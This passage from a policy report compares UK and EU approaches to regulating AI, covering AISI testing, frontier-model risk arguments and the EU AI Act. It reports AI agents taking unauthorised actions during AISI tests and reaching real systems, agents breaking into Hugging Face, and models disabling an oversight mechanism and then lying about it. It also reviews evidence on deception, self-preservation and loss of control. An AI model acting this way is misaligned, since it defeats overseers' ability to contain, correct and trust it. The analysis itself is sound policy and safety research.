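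The proposed bill was much narrower than a general AI statute. A witness complained to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would exclude systems such as the ChatGPT of the time. By then the consultation was late, and the government has still not introduced the bill.

### Testing by agreement

Britain has a testing body instead of a law on frontier models. Sunak's government founded it in 2023, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Narayan attributed the new name partly to AI's growing importance to national security. AISI's researchers examine leading models, often before release, and work with developers to fix the weaknesses they find. Developers take part voluntarily.

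Narayan described this to the Joint Committee on Human Rights as half of a system in which AISI works on risks before release and regulators enforce the law afterwards. When Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, asked which regulators could block a dangerous AI system in advance, the main example he could think of was a 2025 data law that sets conditions for automated decisions. She compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale, but Narayan thought it was more like the internet.

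Onwurah asked whether AISI would become a statutory body. According to ControlAI, the government had promised this in its reply to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, an official growth strategy. Narayan replied that no other institute had such good access to unreleased models and that he saw no reason to reform AISI, but would keep the matter under review.

He has a point about access, since a legal power would add little while developers are willing to share their models, but it would matter if they refused. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee early access or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anybody will act if AISI considers a model unsafe and its developer disagrees. AISI can then advise ministers and try to persuade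 the company, but it cannot stop the release.

Testing also carries risks. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026 in which AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents. Some agents reached real systems outside the test, though AISI found no resulting harm. The incidents show that even government specialists can struggle to contain the systems they are examining, but they provide little evidence about whether developers co-operate. Narayan afterwards defended the voluntary arrangement and declined to rule out a law.

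### From Narayan's doubts to Burnham's compact

Ministers continued to prefer existing law through most of 2026. In May, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. The minister first pointed to the regulations that already apply where people use AI and to the new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

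At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Breese also quoted lawyers, one of whom thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and if they copy without permission, the usual result is a civil claim by the owner. They can also avoid UK copyright law by training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law exists to protect authors, not to make models safe, so a developer that paid for every book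 could still lawfully build a dangerous model.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham changed the tone on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he quotes a letter from AISI. Its officials stressed that they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

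In February Narayan had told the human rights committee that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Sunak's government gathered other countries to discuss AI safety, was an "insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risk. He welcomed governments' shift since then to harms that people were experiencing. Nine months later the prime minister described loss of control as a danger that might be close.

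The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

- people can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

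Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will agree these as a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham did not announce an AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when MPs asked about one, he indicated that common international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable, although Burnham accepted that countries might have to start on safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027. He was also promoting a bill to strengthen cyber security in essential services, but acknowledged that it did not fully deal with AI. Ten days earlier, the government had replied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, three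 days after campaigners wrote to complain of the delay. According to Business Quarter, the reply stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

There is good reason to begin abroad, because most of the companies that develop the leading models are American or Chinese, and a British law would have limited power over what they do in their own laboratories. It could still set conditions for models that firms offer in Britain, and international agreement does not always lead to domestic action. The UK has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI, but has not ratified it. Narayan told the committee in February that he saw no significant obstacle to ratification, only a great deal of work, and that it was still undecided whether the treaty's duties would extend to private companies in general.

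### Flexibility without the monitoring

Flexibility has served Britain well in some respects. Ministers created AISI within months of the white paper, without waiting for Parliament, and Burnham, a Labour prime minister, praised Sunak for it. Ministers also added powers over chatbots without having to reopen a large AI statute. A law drafted in early 2023 might have focused on that year's chatbots and done little about agents that break out of their tests. The 2024 response also cites support for the British approach from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is weak evidence, since binding rules would have applied to those companies first.

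The more serious criticism is that ministers kept the flexible parts of the 2023 plan and neglected the parts meant to show them when to change course. Under the plan, the duty on regulators was to depend on monitoring, and changes to their remits on a search for gaps. Without a complete search, ministers cannot tell whether they have found few gaps because few exist or because nobody has looked for the rest. According to Narayan, ministers noticed the gap over chatbots partly through conversations across Parliament, which cannot replace a systematic search.

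Frontier models raise a different problem. In 2024 the UK government said that legislation would become necessary "once understanding of risk has matured". That condition is reasonable if research keeps up with the technology, but AISI's letter describes a future in which it may not. Ministers who wait until they understand the risk could then find the models already beyond their control.

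## The case that advanced AI creates new kinds of risk

Supporters of dedicated AI rules want to act before anyone fully understands the risk because they think an advanced AI system could cause old harms, such as death, theft and sabotage, in ways that existing law may not handle. The law already forbids causing these harms, but it usually works by finding someone who intended the harm, could have foreseen it, or was in charge of the field in which it happened. Supporters think an AI system could do serious damage when no such person exists, or when it is too late for a court to help.

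People who argue that advanced AI creates new kinds of risk point to five features. It belongs to no single sector. Its developers discover some of its abilities only after training it. It may act on goals that nobody gave it. Nobody can take back a model once its parameters are public. AI is also speeding up the research that leads to the next models.

This differs from the complaint that AI makes ordinary wrongs harder to prove. A job applicant may never learn why a model rejected her, and thousands of small losses may go uninvestigated. In both situations the law recognises the wrong and a wrongdoer can be identified, so better records or a change in the burden of proof might be enough. If the developer kept perfect records and gave them all to the court, the applicant would probably win if they showed discrimination. Someone injured through an ability that nobody knew the model had would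 get a full account of what happened, but might still have no one to sue.

### Frontier models in 2023 and since

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the early version of the case. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not speak for their employers and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper concerns models that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception.

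Anderljung and colleagues' definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. When researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules, it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. British ministers later used a similar case to illustrate the risks of advanced AI. Anderljung and colleagues consider it an easier case because someone who builds a tool to find poisons knows what it is for, unlike the developer of a general model, and a court can hold that person liable.

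"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a 2023 paper, names three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model they have released, and abilities spread quickly from one model to others. The paper argues that sector rules are useful but would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

In 2023 they accepted that the models then in use did not yet seem to pose such risks. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) still reported in *From Principles to Rules* that recent assessments had found no meaningful increase in the risk of biological attack. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is much weaker evidence than showing that the models do help, but the concern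 was now affecting the companies' release decisions.

That account of 2025 comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments set up after the Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Over 100 experts from more than one camp contributed, including Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report recommends no policies, but it contains much of the evidence that supporters of new rules rely on.

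### A model without a sector

Sectoral regulation works because a product's purpose usually determines whose rules apply, but a general-purpose model has no such purpose. Developers train it mainly by *self-supervision*, in which the answers come from the training data itself, for example by having the model fill in words hidden from a text. The same model can then assess borrowers, write children's stories or produce computer code.

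Wang and colleagues identify four differences between such models and the task-specific systems for which lawmakers designed most earlier AI rules.

| | Task-specific AI | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One known task, so different systems raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency | Many unrelated uses, each with its own risks |
| Testing | Compare predictions with known outcomes | Try general benchmarks, which may bear little relation to real use |
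| Legal questions | Mainly discrimination, privacy and fair procedure | Also copyright in what the model produces, defamation and help with weapons |
| Supply chain | Developer and customer often design the system together | Other firms retrain and adapt the model without the developer |

A general AI model is harder to test than a system built for one task. The developer of a loan-scoring system can set aside some past loans, ask the system to predict which borrowers repaid, and check the answers. Another tester can repeat the exercise and should get the same result. A general model has no fixed list of uses to check, and its behaviour may change if a firm retrains it or words its instructions differently.

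Wang and colleagues conclude, however, that regulators should normally control how AI is used, because harm still happens in a particular setting. They also doubt that a single AI framework could replace the separate expertise of copyright lawyers and weapons inspectors.

Anderljung and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the most capable models. Sector rules bind easily identified organizations such as hospitals and banks, but criminals and hostile states, which are more likely to exploit a dangerous ability, do not answer to sector regulators. Both conclusions can be right. A model's wide range of uses is a poor reason to burden its developer if the model can do little damage, but if the model is dangerous, that range explains why no sector regulator can oversee it alone.

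Bengio and colleagues warn that when products in healthcare, finance and education all use the same model, a single fault can affect them all at once, even if the model has no dangerous abilities. Each regulator might see only the cases in its own field and have no power over the developer.

### Abilities that the developer did not know about

Liability depends heavily on foreseeability, and a manufacturer can usually say what its product is for and roughly how it might go wrong. The developer of a large model is less able to do this. As the developer adds data and computing power, the model's overall error rate on its training task tends to fall smoothly, but particular skills can improve much more abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues list modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as skills that appeared quite suddenly in several language models.

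Other researchers dispute whether these sudden jumps in ability are real. The argument holds even if they are right, because nobody can test a model on every task it might perform, and an ability that grew gradually can still go unnoticed.

People also find new abilities after release. Users discovered that asking a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and a model can do more once somebody connects it to a search engine. Faults can stay hidden too. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been in use for years before someone found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers have to put a model in front of a million people before they discover some of what it can do.

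Even a change that looks harmless can make a model less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests.

The law already deals with unexpected side effects from medicines, but it does so by requiring drug companies to run trials before sale and watch for harm afterwards, so the comparison supports new rules for AI. A better objection to new rules is that negligence law could adapt. Each published warning about hidden abilities makes it harder for developers to argue in court that a danger was unforeseeable, and judges could come to treat release without careful testing as negligence. However, they would do so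 only after somebody had been harmed and brought a case, whereas Anderljung and colleagues want developers to test before release.

### Goals that nobody gave

Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, and negligence requires that someone took too little care. Both are hard to prove if a system pursues an aim that neither its developer nor its user chose. Bengio and colleagues explain that one way this could happen is if the developer rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers.

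The system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an AI agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The fear is that an AI system with a mistaken goal, which might be harmless in a weaker system, would resist correction if it were far more capable, because being shut down or retrained would stop it from reaching that goal. In the extreme case, called *loss of control*, AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be impossible or extremely difficult. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others think that is implausible.

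The laboratory evidence is mixed. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Because the researchers had supplied the goal and the instruction to pursue it at all costs, the experiment is better evidence that a model may choose an unauthorised method than that it will develop a goal of its own.

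*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties of AI systems that might contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to make working copies of themselves. Three of the reviewers separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and was likely to hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. This rating is not an estimate of how probable loss of control is.

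Deception had the broadest evidence, while the two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. That may never change for the most dangerous behaviours, because no responsible researcher would give a system a real chance to escape.

Uuk and colleagues thought the evidence leaned slightly against models having *situational awareness*, the ability to use information about themselves and their circumstances. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Situational awareness is hard to assess partly because researchers struggle to distinguish self-knowledge from facts a model may have memorised about itself from its training data.

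Both assessments are already dated. Uuk and colleagues covered systems available up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Both assessments came before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Most leading developers now take the possibility seriously enough to check new models for some of the relevant abilities, according to Bengio and colleagues. Human control is also the first of the four guardrails Burnham has proposed to other governments.

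The strongest objection is that the law does not always require a guilty mind. The owner of a dangerous animal can be liable for an injury they neither wanted nor caused, and a legislature could treat companies that run AI agents the same way. In the Hugging Face case, that company would have been OpenAI. Such strict liability would deal with much of the problem as long as somebody remains in charge of the system. But if control is lost, a court order is useless because nobody can obey it. No legal system has had to deal with a wrongdoer that nobody can sue or switch off, so supporters of new rules can claim that loss of control involves a new outcome as well as a new cause.

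### Release that cannot be undone

Much regulation depends on the power to act after a product or service is in use. Authorities recall cars, withdraw medicines and revoke licences, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every user at once. Neither has this power over the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Websites can remove the model, which hinders casual misuse, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The developer cannot make people install a safer version, and users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

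A developer can also lose control of a model it never meant to publish. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose parameters it shared only with researchers who applied for access. Within a week people had posted the parameters on several websites. A team at Stanford University then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. The team soon took its version offline, partly because of safety concerns, but left the code public.

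An open model cannot be recalled after release, but neither can a chemistry textbook or any other published work, and most democracies do not make authors prove in advance that their books are harmless. Open models also let researchers with little money study AI, and let people use it without sending private data to a company. The permanence of a release is therefore a reason for prior checks only if the model can do something dangerous that a textbook cannot.

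Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that holding back a model gains only a few months also applies. Anderljung and colleagues think those months can be worth having. They compare the delay to how security researchers keep quiet about a flaw until the company responsible has had time to fix it.

The developer can also remove harmful material from a model's training data. A bank or hospital that receives the finished model cannot do this, and neither can its regulator. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing this material can protect a model against later tampering ten times more effectively than safeguards added after training. The model may also lose some useful abilities.

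### Research that outruns the rules

Legislators usually watch a technology, learn from its failures and amend the law. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Some rules are already becoming outdated because they apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now also improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers.

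AI could widen the gap by doing more of the research itself, a trend the AI Security Institute described in its letter to Burnham. The prime minister warned MPs that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

Some of these risks arise before any outsider can buy the product. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have systems more capable than those they sell. A developer that uses such a system for its own research is also its deployer. This use has no customer and belongs to no sector, so rules that apply only from release would come too late to cover it.

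Law has lagged behind technology before, and the lag does no harm by itself. But faster research gives regulators less time to deal with hidden abilities or irreversible releases. This is more a reason for urgency than a separate kind of risk, though it is a good answer to ministers who would wait to legislate until AI is better understood. Bengio and colleagues say such ministers face an "evidence dilemma": early rules may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

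The speed of AI development is also an argument against detailed statutes. Schuett and colleagues favour regulating frontier developers but warn that specific rules soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They would begin with broad principles that are binding on developers, unlike the UK's voluntary ones, and have regulators closely supervise compliance.

### Old harms and new duties

Opponents can raise the same objection to all five claims. However unusual the mechanism, the result is still a death, theft or act of sabotage that the law already forbids. For example, Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, according to the Straits Times, but breaking into a government computer is a crime with or without AI.

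Supporters of new rules can accept this and still want new duties. Killing people was already illegal when the first nuclear reactors were built, but governments also control who may hold nuclear material and how operators run their plants, because prosecution after a meltdown comes too late to prevent the harm. Wang and colleagues, who generally prefer to regulate how technology is used, cite nuclear safety as a case where rules for a specific technology make sense.

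On this view, courts can decide what to punish from the type of harm, but legislators also need to know how the harm comes about, because that shows where somebody could have prevented it. With an advanced model, the chance to prevent harm often comes during the developer's work, when it chooses training data, looks for dangerous abilities, protects the model from thieves or decides whether to publish it. A new mechanism is therefore enough to justify a new duty if existing duties apply only after the last good chance to prevent the harm.

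Developers also have little commercial reason to take these precautions voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues note that many of the harms would fall on people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose business to a less careful rival.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore want governments to create safety standards for frontier developers, require them to report on their work, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Developers would

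- assess a model's risks before releasing it;
- let outside experts examine it;
- use the findings to decide whether and how to release it;
- keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

These duties would apply to any model that *could* have dangerous abilities, because waiting for proof would defeat their purpose. This is the hardest part of the proposal to defend, since it burdens companies whose models turn out to be harmless. Anderljung and colleagues also concede that their definition is not precise enough for a law. They suggest starting with models that need a very large amount of computing power to train, the kind of technical measure that Wang and colleagues distrust.

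Wang and colleagues would allow such measures only as a last resort, when technology-neutral law is demonstrably impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. They think a pandemic engineered with AI's help might qualify. But an attacker would still need biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so Wang and colleagues want regulators to find out which of these obstacles AI weakens before deciding where to intervene.

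Loss of control is clearly severe enough, but the evidence is only "weakly plausible", so the second condition remains in doubt. Uuk and colleagues advise against both dismissing the risk and short-term alarm, and ask governments to invest in realistic tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting. On current evidence, duties to test and report are easier to justify than licences, because they restrict developers less and would supply some of the missing evidence.

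## How the EU AI Act treats old and new risks

One chapter of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) already requires the developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. Most of the Act concerns harms that the law recognised long before AI, such as injury from unsafe products, discrimination by employers and unfair decisions by public bodies.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, justified the Act on the grounds that certain AI systems "may create new risks" to safety and fundamental rights and may make existing risks more likely or more intense. The Act's bans and its rules for high-risk uses deal mainly with existing risks that AI makes worse. The chapter on general-purpose models, which was not in the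 Commission's proposal, is the part that treats AI as a source of new risks.

### Rights that AI makes hard to enforce

Officials set out their reasoning in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021). They traced the problems to five features that they thought set AI apart from earlier technologies. Two of them, continuous adaptation and autonomy, are close to the features that British ministers later used to define AI. The other three were:

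- opacity, because people cannot fully understand how some systems work;
- complexity, because a system has many parts that affect one another;
- dependence on data, because a system can repeat and reinforce the biases in its data.

Opacity and complexity make it hard to detect and prove breaches of existing law. The officials held the people who design and use AI responsible for violations of people's rights, rather than the technology, but expected victims and authorities to struggle to show what had happened. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of a hiring decision that nobody can explain. National governments had already asked in October 2020 for action on opacity and unpredictability, partly to make existing rules easier to enforce, according to the text of the proposal on EU Monitor.

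The officials made a stronger claim about product safety. They thought the causes of harm from complex software were "qualitatively different" from the causes of harm from physical products. A medical scanner trained mostly on one group of patients may misdiagnose others. A factory robot set to maximise the pace of work may hurt someone in a situation its designers did not foresee. An attacker can put stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed sign. In this report's terms, these are new causes of old outcomes, since misdiagnosis and injury at work are familiar harms.

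Product law also had gaps. It did not cover most software sold on its own, software that an owner installed after buying a device, or services that relied on AI. Inspectors checked products before sale and assumed they would stay the same, an unsafe assumption for a system that keeps learning.

The Commission considered filling these gaps by amending the EU's laws on particular products. It also considered a voluntary label and a law for all AI. It preferred one law for high-risk applications, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk and estimated that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million by 2025. That was up to 4 or 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, and checks on compliance might add another 2 to 5 per cent.

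The EU chose a single law partly to prevent national AI rules from diverging. Malta had introduced a voluntary certificate for AI, an official German commission had called for a five-level system of rules, and several other countries were considering binding laws. A company selling across the EU might have had to follow different rules in each member state. The EU passed the Act mainly under its treaty power to remove obstacles to trade between its members, and the UK has no equivalent reason to choose a single law covering all sectors. The form of the Act is therefore poor evidence that EU legislators thought most of AI's risks were new.

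### Banned practices and high-risk uses

The Act sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose. It bans some practices outright, sets detailed rules for high-risk systems, requires openness about others and leaves the rest almost unregulated.

The Commission counts nine bans, including those on social scoring, predicting crimes by profiling individuals, collecting faces from the internet in bulk for facial recognition, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of the banned practices threaten privacy, equality or fair treatment by the state, all of which European law already protected.

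The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth ban this year. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification. The legislators noted that the conduct may already be criminal and justified the ban partly by the scale of abuse that the tools allow. Like the British liability for models that can create child abuse material, the ban gives developers a new duty to prevent an existing harm.

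A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if the law already requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The second covers listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

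Software that ranks job applicants falls under employment. Before selling it, the developer will have to

- identify the risks and reduce them;
- check the training data for bias;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs;
- design it so that a person can oversee it;
- show that it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

The developer then declares that the system complies and enters it in an EU database. The employer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is in use.

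The Act does not change the meaning of discrimination. An applicant still has to rely on equality law, but the Act should ensure that there are records showing how the system works. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain those records through the regulators that enforce the Act. This directly addresses the problem of proof that Australian researchers raised as an objection to relying on existing law.

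The check on high-risk systems before sale is less independent than the label suggests. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can need an assessment by an outside body. Developers of recruitment software, for example, assess their own work, and some may not do it carefully.

The Act also requires developers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark synthetic images, text and sound so that software can detect them. In the cloned-voice case, the dubbing company would have to mark its audio. That could help a phone network that scans calls, but the mother would not hear the mark.

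### The chapter on general-purpose models

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators were still debating the Commission's proposal, which classified systems by their intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes two attempts to deal with this. National governments wanted general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses to meet the high-risk rules, unless their developers excluded such uses in good faith. The European Parliament wanted separate duties for what it called foundation models, including reducing foreseeable risks and recording those that remained.

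The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires every developer to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. The duty to inform other firms reflects the fact that risks can now start in the underlying model, since a company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model cannot otherwise know much about it. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these duties.

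Further duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the supply chain.

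"High-impact capabilities" are hard for a regulator to measure, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations). 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would reach this threshold in under 12 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides.

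The developer of a model with systemic risk must

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and other security threats.

This list resembles what Anderljung and colleagues asked for in 2023, except that developers do not need a licence from the Commission to release a model.

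The Act's wording leaves a great deal open, and a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote with the Commission's support fills in some of the detail. The Commission published it in July 2025. The code names four systemic risks that its signatories must always consider:

| Risk | What the code has in mind | How it is new |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model helps somebody cause an attack or accident | Mainly scale, because more people may be capable of it |
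| Cyber offence | A model helps with large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems | Mainly scale, and cause if the model acts by itself |
| Harmful manipulation | A model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers | Mainly scale |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | Cause, and possibly outcome |

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the Commission a report on each model.

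Judged by this list, the chapter depends less on new harms than its language suggests. Poisoning, sabotage and deceit are old harms, and of the four risks only loss of control could seriously be considered a new outcome. The better justification for the chapter is that it places duties on the developer before release.

Signing the code is voluntary, though the duties in the Act are not. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way. Signing brings limited legal protection. Only *harmonised standards*, which are official technical specifications, give a company a presumption that it complies, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing on the Act's timetable last updated in October 2026. The Commission has not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

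### National authorities and the AI Office

Enforcement is also divided between uses and models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on bans and high-risk systems. They can demand documents, test a system and order a company to withdraw it from sale. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent.

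The Commission alone enforces the chapter on models, through its AI Office. Developers have had duties under that chapter since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and require access to it, including through its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

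The British AI Security Institute has none of these powers and depends on developers' consent. Even the Commission could do little about copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's authority from models to some of the products built from them. If one company develops both a model and a chatbot based on it, the AI Office now supervises the chatbot. It also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still handle the cases where a specialist authority is already in charge, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, and most AI that banks and police forces provide.

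For the products it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. When a national authority suspects a breach, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. These arrangements reduce the risk that 27 national authorities reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, but they also make enforcement depend heavily on one office. EU legislators promised that office "adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget process.

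### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were supposed to start applying in August 2026. EU legislators postponed them a few days before that date.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
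| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the Omnibus, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that should enforce the rules. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and developers need standards to know what that means for a particular product. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament briefing, the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

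The delay also increases the number of systems exempt from the rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them until its developer significantly changes the design. The exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the required checks. Developers update most AI products often, which will limit this, but companies now have a reason to avoid changes that would bring a system under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

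The Omnibus also changed the rules themselves. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Small companies can file simpler paperwork. Under strict conditions, employers and other deployers may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check a system for bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could do this.

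Several changes address the complaint, which Glauner had made about the first draft, that the Act duplicates product law. EU legislators rejected the general charge. They argued that the Act adds to product law because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model. They also pointed out that manufacturers can include the AI checks in their existing risk and quality systems.

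They nevertheless accepted the complaint in particular cases. By August 2027 the Commission must identify requirements that it can limit because product law already gives equal protection. Machinery is now regulated almost entirely under its own law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. The Act already treated cars and aircraft in this way. The EU has therefore chosen sectoral regulation for several of the products in which AI is most likely to injure somebody, even though its Act is the leading example of a horizontal statute. Because it has kept the common requirements, the British question of whether every regulator will notice the same risk is less pressing.

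Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly provide more time. Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and wanted the EU to cut them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, presents it as an advantage that the changes keep the law's main provisions. Raposo is largely right about companies that make recruitment software, since most of the requirements will be the same when they take effect. Raposo's description fits machinery makers and chatbot developers less well, because they are now subject to different rules or a different authority.

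### Lists that go out of date

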